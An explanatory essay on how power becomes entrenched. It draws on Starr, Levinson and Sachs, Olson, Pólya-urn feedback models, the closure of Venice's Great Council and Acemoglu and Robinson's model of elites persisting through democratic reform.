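# How power becomes entrenched: why self-reinforcing orders resist challenge and reversal, and what AI changes

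## What does it mean for power to be entrenched?

An arrangement of power is entrenched when it is hard to change and would outlast the loss of the support or merit that first sustained it. The arrangement may be a ruler's hold on office, a party's majority, a company's command of a market, or a law. Entrenchment occurs in democracies as well as dictatorships. Lawyers, sociologists, political scientists and economists study it, largely in separate literatures. It also comes in degrees. Albert (2017), in *Constitutional Handcuffs*, describes stages of entrenchment for laws and constitutional provisions, from provisional to permanent.

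A government can hold power for a long time without being entrenched. Suppose two governments have each held office for thirty years. In one country, opposition parties raise money freely, newspapers criticise ministers, officials count the votes honestly, and a majority keeps re-electing the government because it likes the results. In the other, business owners who donate to the opposition lose their public contracts, tax inspectors visit opposition candidates, and the ruling party draws the electoral districts. If a recession halved support for both governments, the first would lose the next election, but the second might well survive, because it has stayed in office by punishing opposition and could keep doing so after the recession.

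Levinson and Sachs (2015), in *Political Entrenchment and Public Law*, distinguish laws that are entrenched from laws that have only lasted a long time. Bans on homicide have lasted for centuries, but hardly anyone would call them entrenched, because a majority would happily pass them again.

### De jure power, de facto power and contestability

De jure power is power that formal rules assign, such as votes, offices and vetoes. De facto power comes from wealth, weapons, connections or the ability to organise, regardless of the formal rules. A general whose troops surround the parliament has a lot of de facto power but may have no de jure power over legislation.

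People can use either kind to obtain the other. After the American Civil War, Republicans in Congress sought the vote for Black men in the South, partly from conviction and partly to secure their party's dominance. When Reconstruction ended, as Levinson and Sachs recount, Southern Democrats drove Black voters from the polls by force and fraud. The violence helped them win office, and they then used poll taxes and literacy tests to keep Black voters away, legal barriers that lasted into the 1960s.

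An incumbent is whoever currently holds a position of power. Contestability is how easily a challenger could replace the incumbent or force it to change course. Some incumbents never lose office but are still contestable, because they give way whenever enough people object. Entrenchment lowers contestability. Lock-in is extreme entrenchment, in which reversal becomes practically impossible for a very long time. Very few arrangements in history would meet this definition, but many writers use "lock-in" far more loosely. *The politics of decarbonization and the catalytic impact of subnational climate experiments* uses it for any policy with immediate durability, such as a newly passed law.

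### Three routes to entrenchment

In *Entrenchment* (2019), the Princeton sociologist Paul Starr gives a general account of how arrangements become hard to reverse. He distinguishes deliberate entrenchment from two kinds that can happen without a plan.

Starr calls the deliberate kind strategic entrenchment. In an interview with DiMaggio in *Democracy's Long Game*, he described it as the pursuit of irreversibility, in which people who hold power temporarily build a high barrier against their successors. They may write a policy into a constitution, or hand a decision to a court or central bank that voters don't directly control. European landowners did it through inheritance law. Primogeniture passed the whole estate to the eldest son and entail stopped him from selling it, so the land and the political influence that went with it stayed intact for generations. Starr thinks the motive is often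 strongest in a long-dominant group that sees a change coming, such as a shift in the makeup of the population.

An arrangement can become entrenched without anyone intending it, because people adapt to it and eventually would lose more by undoing it than by putting up with it. After American employers began offering health insurance, insurers and workers came to depend on it, which later gave them reason to resist a single public system. Starr calls this "lock-in," in a weaker sense than the one above. The sums at stake can be enormous. Starr told DiMaggio that in 1860 American slave owners had more money invested in slaves than all investors had in the country's railroads and manufacturing combined. Social scientists use the term path dependence for the general process in which early steps make later changes of course increasingly difficult.

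Social and cultural entrenchment works through beliefs and habits that families, neighbours and colleagues pass on and enforce on one another. One person who stops conforming suffers for it and changes little. For more than 140 years no American president served a third term, though the Constitution did not yet forbid it. But as Wolfe points out in *The Eternal Power Elite*, his review of the book, nobody can enforce this kind of custom against a person willing to ignore it. Presidential candidates released their tax returns for forty years, until Donald Trump declined to and still won.

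Wolfe's main complaint is that Starr gives too little weight to culture. His example is *Roe v. Wade*, the 1973 decision in which the Supreme Court made access to abortion a constitutional right. Wolfe argues that by taking the question out of ordinary politics, the Court also gave opponents a grievance to organise around for decades. The Court overturned *Roe* in 2022, after Wolfe's review appeared. Evidently, people can mobilise against a barrier to reversal and later remove it, so entrenchment is riskier than it looks to those who have just won. An arrangement can also stop fitting the conditions around it. In *Book Review*, the economist Saint-Paul (2022) takes this to be Starr's explanation of crises, in which the balance of power shifts while custom stays the same, and the tension sometimes ends in violence.

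### Formal and functional entrenchment

Levinson and Sachs focus more narrowly on the tools that politicians use. Formal entrenchment works through the legal rules for political change. A constitution may require supermajorities for amendment. A legislature may try to pass a statute that its successors cannot repeal, which American courts have long refused to allow. A party may redraw districts or restrict the vote. Levinson and Sachs cite evidence that parties in full control of a state government have drawn maps that gave them, on average, six percent more seats than the other party's maps would have.

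Functional entrenchment gets the same results with ordinary policies that change who can win later. Levinson and Sachs describe three ways to do this without changing election rules, using the example of a coalition that has just passed strict climate laws and expects to lose power soon. The coalition could strengthen its allies or weaken its opponents, for instance by setting up a market in emission permits, which would give firms holding permits a reason to defend the regulations. It could change the membership of the political community by driving polluting industries abroad, and so out of domestic politics. Or it could shift decisions to a friendlier body, such as a sympathetic agency that elections affect only slowly.

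In their real case, Wisconsin's Republican legislature sharply limited collective bargaining by public-sector unions in 2011. These unions tend to fund and staff Democratic campaigns, and the legislature exempted those that had endorsed the Republican governor, Scott Walker. The party's leader in the state senate said openly that the loss of union money would make Barack Obama's re-election harder. Obama still won Wisconsin in 2012, and Walker stayed in office until he lost to a Democrat in 2018. So a policy may give a party an advantage in later elections without guaranteeing that it wins.

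Social Security, the American public pension, is the standard example of functional entrenchment. Franklin Roosevelt designed it so that no later politician could scrap it. Congress could repeal it by an ordinary vote, but on the usual account, the large body of pensioners and future pensioners that the programme created protects it. Levinson and Sachs note that most Americans may simply have gone on wanting it, in which case it is no more entrenched than the law against murder.

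Scholars disagree about what counts as entrenchment. Suppose people came to like Social Security because they lived under it. Levinson and Sachs take preferences as they find them, so they would not count this as entrenchment, only obstacles to what a majority now wants. Starr includes entrenchment through culture, which would count much more. The narrower rule is easier to apply, but it can miss entrenchment by a government that manufactured its majority through control of the television stations. Judging such a case requires asking what people would want if they could hear the other side, which is hard to establish.

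Policies also don't reliably create their own defenders. In *The Struggle to Remake Politics* (2013), a study of Obama's health and banking reforms, Patashnik and Zelizer argue that political scientists have underestimated how fragile inherited policies are. Whether a reform reshapes politics in its own favour depends on its design and on how its opponents respond.

It also matters what has become entrenched. Levinson and Sachs imagine that Republicans in Ohio take the vote away from the poor. The Democrats lose for a while, then move towards the richer electorate that remains, and soon the two parties compete evenly again. Neither party is entrenched any longer, but the wealthier voters and the policies they prefer are. Counting how often office changes hands would not reveal this.

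### When people want entrenchment

Starr uses the term neutrally, applying it to the rule of law as readily as to aristocratic privilege. Most people want some things entrenched. A right to criticise the government gives little protection if the government can repeal it whenever it becomes inconvenient. Investors, pensioners and couples planning a family rely on rules staying roughly the same. Gilbert's *The Law and Economics of Entrenchment* adds an economic argument that, because changing the law has its own costs, majority rule can leave a society worse off even when voters are rational and no minority cares unusually strongly about the outcome. Entrenchment also has a practical use in climate policy, where a programme that must run for decades achieves little if each new government cancels the last one's work.

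The usual objection to entrenchment is that it lets past majorities bind present ones, who know more about present conditions. The barriers that protect wise decisions also protect foolish ones just as well. Levinson and Sachs look for a principle that separates acceptable from objectionable entrenchment, but are not persuaded by the candidates. They conclude by doubting that the concept has clear boundaries.

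Contestability gives at least a partial answer. A supermajority rule that protects free speech or regular elections preserves challengers' means of winning later. The same kind of rule can close off those means when it keeps a ruling party's appointees in place after voters have turned against the party, as in Hungary after 2010. Many cases fall in between, such as an independent central bank, which restrains whoever governs but also keeps a large part of economic policy away from people who may have good reason to want it changed.

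### Why small groups organise more easily

A majority that dislikes an arrangement often fails to remove it. The economist Mancur Olson gave the classic explanation in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965). If a group will share a benefit whether or not each member helps to obtain it, each member is tempted to leave the work to others. This is the collective action problem, and Olson argued that it gets worse as groups grow.

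Suppose a sugar tariff raises the profits of five producers by $10 million a year each, or $50 million in total, and costs 100 million households $1 a year each, or $100 million in total. A lobbying campaign for or against the tariff costs $2 million and succeeds if nobody opposes it. Any one producer could pay for a campaign alone and still gain $8 million that year. Two cents from each household would also pay for a campaign. But if the other households pay, a household saves its dollar whether or not it contributes, and if they don't, its two cents are too little to fund a campaign. So no household contributes, and the tariff remains in place even though it costs households $50 million a year more than producers gain.

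If *n* members of a group would share a total benefit *V* equally, and winning it costs *C*, a member has reason to bear the cost alone only when *V/n* is greater than *C*. Each producer's share is $10 million, which exceeds the $2 million cost, but each household's share is only $1.

Olson explained many of the cases in which large groups do organise. A union or association can offer benefits that only members receive, such as insurance or legal help, or it can make membership compulsory. People also organise out of conviction, which his model explains less well. Voting takes little effort, so a scattered majority that could never succeed by lobbying may still get its way through elections. America's pensioners, for example, are a very large group and a politically powerful one. Size is still a handicap, and a serious one where elections are weak, because everyone benefits from removing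 a bad ruler but the people who march against him bear the risk.

### Organised minorities

The Italian jurist Gaetano Mosca argued in *The Ruling Class*, first published in 1896, that an organised minority governs every society. He reasoned that a hundred people who act together will beat a thousand who do not, because they can face the thousand one at a time.

The sociologist Robert Michels looked for the same pattern in Europe's socialist parties, especially the German Social Democrats, where it should have been weakest because they were committed to equality. *Political Parties* (1911) describes how it arose anyway. A mass party cannot settle daily business by assembly, so it appoints officials. The officials learn the procedures, run the newspapers and control the funds, while most members stay home. Soon the party cannot easily do without them, and they begin to treat the party's survival,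 with themselves in charge, as the goal. Michels called this the iron law of oligarchy.

Calling this a law was too strong. Seymour Martin Lipset, Martin Trow and James Coleman found a clear exception in *Union Democracy* (1956), a study of the American printers' union, where two internal parties regularly voted each other out of office. Even if some minority always rules, it need not be the same one, and Mosca himself wrote at length about ruling classes that lost power. Where organised minorities compete and outsiders can dismiss them, power is concentrated but can still be contested. Power becomes entrenched when holding a position gives people the means to keep it.

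### How to detect it

Entrenchment is defined by what would happen if conditions changed, so the best evidence comes from times when they did. An incumbent may lose support. In 2012 Republicans kept their majority in the US House of Representatives with 1.4 million fewer votes nationwide than the Democrats, and Levinson and Sachs cite a suggestion that gerrymandering helped them do so. The size of such a gap is a rough measure of entrenchment, since a party that can hold power with 40 percent of a two-party vote is more entrenched than one that needs 48. An incumbent may also perform badly, as when a government loses a war or a company's product becomes plainly worse than a rival's, and we can see whether it loses its position as a result. Or an incumbent may lose its legal backing. In 1870 the Fifteenth Amendment barred states from denying the vote on grounds of race, but the power of Southern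 Democrats had never rested on the law alone, and within a few decades they had rebuilt an almost entirely white electorate.

Each test needs a point of comparison, and Levinson and Sachs identify two in common use. The first is how hard the arrangement would be to change under simple majority rule, and the second is how hard it was to create. The two can give different results. Amending the US Constitution takes far more than a majority, so it is entrenched by the first standard. Whether it is entrenched by the second is doubtful, because its founders also needed supermajorities to adopt it.

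Entrenchment is hardest to judge when nobody is challenging the incumbent. The incumbent may be well liked, or may have made challenge so hopeless that nobody tries. Observers can also overestimate entrenchment. Starr remarked to DiMaggio that institutions may look firmly entrenched in law only because no determined opponent has yet tried to undermine them.

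## How does holding power help a group to keep it?

A party that wins an election can appoint judges, redraw districts and give its supporters public jobs, any of which may help it win the next election. This is positive feedback, in which having more of something now makes it easier to gain more later. Economists call one form of it increasing returns. Positive feedback can turn a small lead into a permanent monopoly, but its effect is often much smaller. A simple probability model helps to explain why.

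### The Pólya urn

The model is named after the mathematician George Pólya. An urn starts with one red ball and one black ball. Someone draws a ball at random, puts it back and adds another of the same colour. The chance of drawing red first is 1/2. If the first ball is red, the urn holds two red balls and one black, so the chance of red rises to 2/3. If the second ball is also red, the chance rises to 3/4. If the second ball is black, the urn holds two of each colour and the chance returns to 1/2.

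After two draws the urn holds one, two or three red balls, each with a chance of 1/3. After any number of draws, all possible splits are equally likely. But once the urn holds 100 balls, a single draw changes the share of red by less than one percentage point. The share settles near some value, perhaps 12 or 70 percent, and stays there.

Pierson (2000), in *Increasing Returns, Path Dependence, and the Study of Politics*, borrowed the urn from the economist W. Brian Arthur, who studied competition between technologies. Arthur attributed four properties to processes of this kind:

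- Unpredictability: chance decides the early draws, and the early draws have large effects.
- Inflexibility: ten extra black balls would transform an urn of four balls but hardly affect an urn of ten thousand.
- Nonergodicity: accidents don't average out. An early run of heads stops mattering in a long series of coin tosses, whereas an early run of red balls makes red likelier on every later draw.
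- Possible inefficiency: if black balls were worth more than red ones, the urn could still fill up with red.

One colour almost never takes over a Pólya urn completely. The chance of drawing red exactly equals red's share of the balls, so the feedback preserves whatever share has emerged rather than pushing it to an extreme. In the long run, one colour makes up more than 90 percent of the balls in only one urn in five.

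If the feedback is stronger than proportional, one colour eventually starts winning every draw. Suppose the chance of drawing each colour is proportional to the square of its number of balls. With two red balls and one black, the chance of red is 4/5, and after another red it is 9/10. In slightly more than half of these urns, the first colour drawn also comes up on every later draw. If the feedback is weaker than proportional, the shares drift back towards half and half.

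So a party could benefit from feedback for a century and still face an opposition that holds 40 percent of the offices. To get rid of the opposition, the party would need a stronger advantage, such as an electoral system that turns a small lead in votes into a large lead in seats, or the power to write the rules for the next election.

Pierson reserves the term "path dependence" for processes with increasing returns. Other scholars apply it to any sequence in which earlier events affect later ones, which covers nearly all of history. Page (2006), in *Path Dependence*, argues that increasing returns are neither sufficient nor necessary for path dependence. They are not sufficient because two technologies may both improve with use, but if one improves so fast that it would win from any starting point, history makes no difference to the result. They are not necessary because if a valley has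 room for only one dam, whoever builds first shuts out everyone else, even if the dam never becomes more useful. Likewise, a family may have governed for two centuries because each year in office made it stronger, or simply because its ancestors took the only seats.

### Why politics is prone to feedback

Arthur traced increasing returns in technology to high set-up costs, learning through use, the benefits of using what others use, and people's wish to choose the technology most likely to win. The economist Douglass North found all four in institutions. He argued that people adapt to the rules they live under, so if the rules reward piracy, they will invest in getting good at piracy.

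Pierson thinks that politics is at least as prone to such processes as markets are, for four reasons. The first is that most political action is collective. Few people want to give money or time to a party that nobody else supports, especially since coming second may bring nothing, so they tend to join organisations that already look strong. Pierson cites Theda Skocpol's study of 58 American voluntary associations that had at some point enrolled more than 1 percent of the population (or half that, for single-sex groups). Of the 40 founded before 1900, 19 stayed above that threshold for at least five decades, but only ten were still above it when she wrote. This persistence is impressive, but it may partly reflect a lasting demand for what the associations offered.

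Many political institutions are also binding. Citizens who dislike their tax code can't switch to another the way customers switch shops, unless they leave the country. Meanwhile, people come to depend on existing arrangements, as American workers did on health insurance from their employers.

Pierson's third reason is political authority. People in office can use it to rewrite the rules in their favour, so a slight advantage may grow into a large one. Arthur's account of technology has no counterpart to this.

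Finally, it is hard to tell what works in politics, because nothing like a price measures success and years may separate a decision from its results. People fit ambiguous evidence into the views they already hold, so mistaken beliefs can last a long time. Politicians' short time horizons and constitutions that favour the status quo make it even harder to change course.

The economists Stan Liebowitz and Stephen Margolis doubt that feedback often traps people in bad arrangements. In a critique that Pierson answers at length, they argue that a better alternative is a business opportunity. An investor who sees that a neglected technology would pay more in the long run can finance it, and patents let its owners keep much of the gain. If nobody could have known at the time that the alternative was better, Liebowitz and Margolis don't regard the outcome as inefficient in any useful sense. Critics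 also dispute the best-known examples, such as the QWERTY keyboard and VHS's victory over Betamax.

Pierson accepts that the argument has considerable merit for firms choosing between technologies. But it applies less well to politics, where nobody can patent a constitution or raise venture capital for a fairer court system. A ruling group may also know that another arrangement would make the country richer, and block it because the group itself would be poorer or less secure. Learning and competition would not correct this, because the group has not made a mistake.

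### How winners turn a victory into a lasting advantage

James Mahoney, quoted in Ferrara's *The Development of Political Institutions* (2022), describes a cycle in which an institution gives one group an advantage, the group uses that advantage to expand the institution, and the expansion makes the group even more powerful.

A victory can start such a loop in several ways. The winners may gain money and jobs, which they can give to supporters and withhold from opponents. They may gain control of the rules, as Southern Democrats did after Reconstruction. Onlookers also learn which side is stronger, so ambitious people join the winners and donors desert the losers. Over time, people may come to see the new arrangement as right. Ferrara describes a parallel loop, in which an institution sets the standard by which people later judge its legitimacy.

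Yet researchers often struggle to detect the effects of power. In *Power and path dependence*, Pierson (2015) notes that studies of the US Congress have found very little evidence that campaign donations or lobbying systematically change votes. One large study found virtually no link between interest groups' resources and their success. Pierson finds this puzzling, given how much economic inequality has grown over the same period.

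Feedback may explain this. Drawing on John Gaventa's study of an Appalachian mining valley, Pierson argued in his earlier article that power can become harder to see as it becomes more unequal. Evenly matched opponents fight openly, but when one side is much stronger, the other expects to lose and stops trying. Eventually the weaker side may not think of the arrangement as something people could change. A researcher who compares donations with votes in a single year would then find little conflict and little influence, just as if everyone were content. Researchers can better distinguish the two cases by following the same families or organisations for a long time, before and after some of them gain control of the rules. Medieval Venice's records make this possible.

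### How trade opened up Venice

In principle the Venetians elected their head of state, the doge. But *International Trade and Institutional Change* (Puga and Trefler, 2014) reports that every doge between 810 and 1032 was related to another doge, and that most came from three dynasties.

Trade then made new people rich. In the 960s the Byzantine Empire regained control of the eastern Mediterranean sea lanes, and Venetians expanded their trade with Constantinople and the Levant. Endorsing one of the doge's documents was a mark of status, and the number of endorsers rose from 65 on a document from 960 to 128 on one from 982. On average, 59 percent of endorsers came from families that do not appear in any earlier Venetian document. In 1032, after a revolt, a silk merchant named Domenico Flabanico became doge. From then on, doges could not appoint their successors and had to abide by the decisions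 of a court of two judges.

The merchants gained more power in 1172. After a disastrous naval expedition against Byzantium, a mob killed the doge, and the leading families established a parliament, the Great Council. Within a few decades, doges could do almost nothing without the consent of councillors whom the Great Council elected.

Poorer Venetians could share in the profits of trade through a contract called the colleganza. An investor who stayed in Venice put up the money, and a travelling merchant took the goods abroad. In the standard version the traveller kept a quarter of any profit, and the investor received the rest and bore any loss. A man with no capital could start as a traveller and later become an investor. Zaccaria Stagnario, the grandson of a slave, sailed to Constantinople on such a contract in 1199. By 1207 he held public office there and was financing other men's voyages.

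At this stage positive feedback was spreading power more widely. Trade enriched new merchants, who won institutions that protected trade and so enriched more merchants. This threatened the established families. Puga and Trefler compiled the 8,178 legible names in the surviving membership lists of the Great Council from 1261 to 1296. At the start, 21 families held half the seats. By the mid-1290s, 50 families that had been absent at the start held 13 percent of the seats, and 47 of the original 162 families had none. The Falier, a rich and well-connected family that had produced two doges, fell from sixth place to seventeenth.

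### The closure of the Great Council

The old families tried to change the rules. Four motions failed between 1286 and 1296, but the Great Council passed one in February 1297. Recent members would now return automatically if 12 members of the Council of Forty, a smaller body controlled by older, powerful families, approved. Newcomers faced much higher barriers, which further measures raised. By 1323 only men whose fathers and grandfathers had sat in the Great Council could join it. Historians call this restriction of membership the *Serrata*, or closure.

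Puga and Trefler explain the timing of the council's closure with a model of revolt. Some people are rich enough to sit in the council, and others of middling wealth hope to get in. A member is stronger in a fight than an outsider because members control the state's forces. A revolt against closure succeeds if the rich have less combined strength than the people hoping to get in. Suppose that one member is as strong as three outsiders, and that 45 percent of the population is of middling wealth. If 10 percent is rich, they can match only 30 percent, and a revolt would succeed. If 15 percent is rich, they can match all 45 percent and are strong enough to close the council. Trade makes more people rich, and so can eventually give the rich the strength to shut others out.

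Restricting trade as well would harm everyone outside the council, not just those hoping to enter. In the same example, the rich would face 85 percent of the population and could win only if they grew to 25 percent by bringing others over to their side. So the model implies that the council would admit some of the newly rich before restricting trade.

The council grew during the closure, from an average of 415 members to around 950. Of the 257 families in it by 1323, 107 had held no seats in the years just before the closure, and 76 of these appear in none of the surviving earlier lists. *An analysis of colleganza contracts in the Republic of Venice* (Merelo-Guervós and Molinari, 2025) found that families were more likely to be admitted if they had more contracts and were more central in the contract network. This fits the idea that the council took in the outsiders who could have caused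 it the most trouble, though it could also mean that well-connected people had friends to vote for them.

The closure therefore mostly harmed people who would have risen later. A man like Stagnario who started out a century after him could grow rich but could not join the council. Families already on the council became much less likely to lose their place. About 1.2 percent of them dropped out each year before the closure, and about 0.14 percent afterwards.

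The council also used force. In 1300 a commoner named Boccono and eleven associates forced their way into its chamber, apparently intending to kill several members. The authorities executed the intruders the same night. A larger uprising in 1310 failed after a defector revealed the plan and a storm disrupted communication between the two groups of rebels. The council then set up the Council of Ten to hunt down the rebels' supporters, and it grew into a permanent body for repressing opposition, with its own police. Historians disagree about whether the rebels mainly opposed the closure or were pursuing personal and family quarrels. Either way, the new order could easily have fallen in its first years.

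### Who lost access to trade

The nobles then turned to trade. Galleys carried the most valuable goods, such as silk and spices. In the 1320s the state took over the galley fleets and auctioned the use of the ships to nobles only. A law of 1324, which the state enforced on and off, also prohibited merchants from shipping goods worth more than their own assessed wealth. This excluded travellers with little capital of their own, whom the colleganza had helped most.

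Puga and Trefler looked for the effects in the 381 colleganza contracts that survive from 1073 to 1342. They counted merchants as commoners if their families never had a seat in the Great Council between 1261 and 1323.

| Period | Surviving contracts | Contracts involving a commoner | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1241–1261 | 59 | 30 | 51% |
| 1310–1323 | 81 | 22 | 27% |
| 1324–1342 | 34 | 1 | 3% |

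No contracts survive from 1262 to 1309, and different notaries may have served different kinds of client. But one notary, Felice de Merlis, worked both before and after 1324. Commoners took part in 7 of his 44 contracts from 1317 to 1323 and in 1 of 34 afterwards. This supports the main result, though with such small numbers chance could account for part of the drop. Commoners continued to trade bulk goods on less profitable routes.

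Most nobles did not profit for long either. Over the next two centuries a few families took over the galleys. In 1496 three Marcello brothers held all 24 shares in one galley on a particular route, and by 1500 they held every share in two of the route's three galleys. Families that controlled a convoy could fix prices at both ends of its route. In 1506 the merchant Michiel da Lezze told his son to collude with other galley operators to push down the price of wool in Valencia, and in Venice they colluded again to push it up.

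Controlling a convoy took enormous sums, which families pooled through marriage. Puga and Trefler traced 6,959 noble marriages between 1400 and 1599. In the 1400s, the most central 10% of families in the marriage network had all ranked in the top quarter by council seats before the closure. None of the families that entered during the closure became important in the network. An early lead didn't guarantee success, since the Tron and the Venier, both prominent before 1297, gradually lost their place in the galley trade.

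Venice fits the theory of feedback well, but Page's objection applies to part of the evidence. The law of 1323 would have kept the same families in the council even if their seats had brought them no further gains. The narrowing within the nobility is better evidence of feedback, because every noble family had a hereditary seat, yet the families that had been strongest before the closure grew stronger relative to the rest.

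It is less clear that the closure made Venice as a whole worse off. In a draft of the same study, Puga and Trefler (2012) suggested that the closure helped the city by restraining the clan feuds that ravaged other European cities.

### Orders that undermine themselves

An arrangement can also destroy the conditions it depends on. *A Theory of Endogenous Institutional Change* (Greif and Laitin, 2004) argues that an institution lasts as long as people find it in their interest to go along with it, which depends on background conditions such as how wealth is distributed or how strong rival clans are. The institution may slowly change these conditions, even though they look fixed from one year to the next. It reinforces itself if the changes lead people to go along with it in a wider range of situations, and undermines itself if that range shrinks. An institution that is undermining itself may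 look stable for decades, then fail after a shock it would have survived earlier.

Greif and Laitin compare Venice with Genoa. From 1194 the Genoese hired an outsider, the podestà, to govern them, with enough soldiers to deter any clan from seizing the city. The peace was good for trade, but the clans kept their separate identities and went on building their strength, and eventually the podestà could no longer maintain the balance of power between them. In Venice, where clans had less to gain from fighting for control of the state, clan rivalry gradually weakened.

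Venice's closed order also undermined itself in some ways. The council had placated potential rebels by giving their descendants hereditary seats. After the plague of 1348 and the wars with Genoa, many nobles were poor but could still vote. In 1367, against strong opposition from the richest families, they passed a law requiring the Great Council to approve all candidates for government jobs. Later laws reserved particular jobs for poor nobles. Meanwhile, the galley monopoly encouraged other nobles to turn away from maritime trade. By the mid-1500s, industry had overtaken maritime activity as the main driver of the Venetian economy. The ruling families had thus helped weaken the trade that first made them powerful, but the republic survived until 1797.

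## Why do elites often survive a change of the rules?

Between 1865 and 1870 the United States abolished slavery and gave Black men the vote. Yet large landowners in the South went on growing cotton with cheap Black labour well into the twentieth century. Latin American governments abolished forced labour and kept rewriting their constitutions (Bolivia had eleven in the nineteenth century), but in many countries landed families still dominated politics and kept rural wages low. In *Persistence of Power, Elites and Institutions*, the economists Acemoglu and Robinson (2006) explain such cases with a model in which a democratic reform takes de jure power away from an elite but also gives it a stronger reason to acquire de facto power, for instance by bribing politicians, taking over parties or paying armed gangs.

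### How an elite makes up for lost votes

In the model, the elite are *M* landowners and the citizens are a very large number of workers. The two groups contest power every year. The winner decides how the labour market works that year and whether the country will be a democracy (*D*) or a nondemocracy (*N*) the next year. Citizens choose competitive wages and democracy. Landowners choose nondemocracy and labour repression, which holds wages down to what workers could earn by producing on their own.

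Before each contest, every landowner decides how much to spend on the elite's de facto power. If each spends *θ*, the elite's power is *φMθ*, where *φ* is the amount of power that one unit of money buys. The citizens are too numerous to raise money of their own, for the reasons Olson gave. But they always have some power, *ω*, which varies unpredictably from year to year. In a democracy they also have a bonus, *η*, which stands for their votes and for the help that parties give them in organising. The elite wins if its power at least matches theirs:

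- in a dictatorship, when *φMθ* ≥ *ω*
- in a democracy, when *φMθ* ≥ *ω* + *η*

A victory is worth *G* to one landowner. *G* includes the extra profit from low wages this year and the advantage of starting next year in a dictatorship. Another unit of spending costs the landowner 1 and raises the elite's power by *φ*, which makes victory slightly more likely. The landowner keeps spending until the increase in the chance of winning from one more unit, multiplied by *G*, falls to 1.

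A victory is worth the same whether the country is now a democracy or a dictatorship, and money buys the same amount of power. So landowners stop spending at the same chance of winning in both. This means that the elite's power in a dictatorship, *φMθ(N)*, must equal its power in a democracy minus the citizens' bonus, *φMθ(D)* − *η*. Rearranging gives:

*θ(D)* = *θ(N)* + *η*/(*φM*)

Suppose there are 20 landowners, a unit of money buys one unit of power, and the democratic bonus is 10. Each landowner then spends 10/20 = 0.5 more in a democracy than in a dictatorship. If each would spend 1 in a dictatorship, the elite has 20 units of power there and wins whenever *ω* is 20 or less. In a democracy each spends 1.5, so the elite has 30 units and wins whenever *ω* + 10 is 30 or less, which is again when *ω* is 20 or less. If *ω* is 20 or less in 80 percent of years, the elite wins in 80 percent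 of years under both regimes.

Acemoglu and Robinson call this result invariance. The country still switches between democracy and dictatorship, and wages still rise and fall, but this year's regime has no effect on the chance of labour repression. On average, workers gain nothing from democracy, though it costs the landowners 10 extra units a year.

The landowners also have a collective action problem. If a victory is worth 100 to each of them, each stops spending when another unit would add only one percentage point to the chance of winning. That unit would be worth 1 to each of the 20 landowners, but the one who pays for it counts only his own gain. The elite would be stronger if fewer people owned the same land, because each would have more at stake, or if repression were more profitable. If workers had better opportunities outside the plantations, landowners could not push wages down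 as far and would spend less on power.

### When the elite can't fully compensate

Exact invariance depends on the special assumptions that the bonus adds to the citizens' power and that every unit of money buys the same amount of power. Under other assumptions, the elite still responds to democracy by spending more, but may recover only part of what it lost. Acemoglu and Robinson (2008) therefore describe the offset as partial or full in the published version.

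A democracy may limit the elite's methods, for example by prosecuting landowners who hire gunmen or buy politicians. Money then buys less power, so landowners stop spending sooner and win less often than they would in a dictatorship. Democracy and dictatorship therefore both tend to last once established. Both also tend to last if landowners who regain power can't immediately undo democracy's reforms. Regaining power is then worth less to them, but they also fight harder to prevent democracy in the first place.

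A somewhat larger bonus makes the elite win more often, because democracy becomes worse for landowners and they spend more to avoid it. In the example above this effect is tiny, since doubling the bonus would add less than 0.5 to a prize of 100. A very large bonus can instead make democracy permanent. If citizens, even in their worst year, are stronger than an elite that spends nothing, a small contribution from one landowner achieves nothing. Nobody then contributes if each landowner expects the others to give nothing. Under the same conditions, though, landowners may still contribute if they expect one another to, so even a very large bonus doesn't guarantee that democracy lasts.

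Acemoglu and Robinson conclude that a new democracy should change the voting rules and also limit the elite's ability to buy power or reduce the profits that make power worth buying. They cite England's Glorious Revolution of 1688, which replaced the king, strengthened Parliament and changed who controlled economic resources.

### Captured democracy

In the basic model, an elite that wins always abolishes democracy. Real elites often leave elections in place and still get the labour laws they want. Acemoglu and Robinson therefore add a version in which overthrowing a regime takes more power than setting economic policy. Suppose the citizens of a democracy have 25 units of power, including their bonus, and the elite has 30. The elite can impose labour repression. But if ending democracy takes a lead of 15, the elite would need 40 units, so democracy survives. The result is a captured democracy,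 in which the elite still gets the economic institutions it prefers.

In this version, labour repression is more likely in a democracy than in a dictatorship. A dictatorship already has a margin of safety, because citizens also need a large lead to overthrow it, so landowners gain little security by spending more on political power. They have more to gain from spending in a democracy, because it might bring the regime down. It usually doesn't, but the power they have bought helps them win disputes over wages.

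If workers cared only about wages, they would have no reason to support such a democracy, so the model assumes that they also value democracy for its own sake. The prediction that repression is more common in democracies also depends on how the citizens' power varies. If it varied differently, the elite might capture a democracy only some of the time.

Acemoglu and Robinson's examples include Colombia, where Liberals and Conservatives have competed in elections since 1850. After a civil war in the 1950s, the two parties agreed to divide the legislature equally and alternate the presidency for 16 years. A new party, the Unión Patriótica, won 14 seats in the national legislature in 1986. According to Amnesty International, more than 500 of the party's members had been murdered by 1988, probably with the involvement of soldiers and officials. Acemoglu and Robinson conjecture that elite dominance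 of this kind helped to keep rural labour cheap. They offer their historical cases as illustrations rather than tests.

In the model, the same landowners stay rich, win power and hold down wages. A proper test has to measure these outcomes separately, because in practice a family can stay rich after it loses office, and a policy can remain after the people who introduced it are gone.

### Policies that survived: the American South

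The South after the Civil War is the model's main example of a policy that outlived the rules supporting it. Planters lost their slaves but kept their land after President Andrew Johnson blocked a plan to give freed families 40 acres each. The planters first tried to bring back supervised gangs of field workers. When the freed people refused, planters turned to other ways of keeping labour cheap.

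In 1865 Alabama's legislature passed a Black Code with two laws meant to stop workers from leaving the plantations. A vagrancy law let the authorities punish Black people who were not working, and an "enticement" law prohibited employers from luring away one another's workers. Planters also used Ku Klux Klan terror to keep workers from leaving. Southern states spent little on schools, apparently in part because educated workers were more likely to move away. By 1900 all but two of the states outside the South had made schooling compulsory, but in the South only Kentucky had.

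Reconstruction fits the idea that limits on an elite's methods can make democracy effective. While federal troops occupied the South, Republicans could compete for office there and made some social changes. President Rutherford Hayes withdrew the troops in 1877. Southern Democrats later disfranchised most Black voters and many poor white ones, so the South was not really a captured democracy. Its low-wage plantation economy lasted until after the Second World War.

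Repression did not fully restore the old labour system. *The Intergenerational Effects of a Large Wealth Shock* (Ager, Boustan and Eriksson, 2019) argues that planters never fully stopped freed people from moving, and so had to pay them more than they had spent on feeding and housing slaves. Planters wanted freed people to work in gangs, but freed people wanted their own farms. Sharecropping was a compromise in which each family worked a separate plot for a share of the crop. Historians still dispute how much power planters had over wages.

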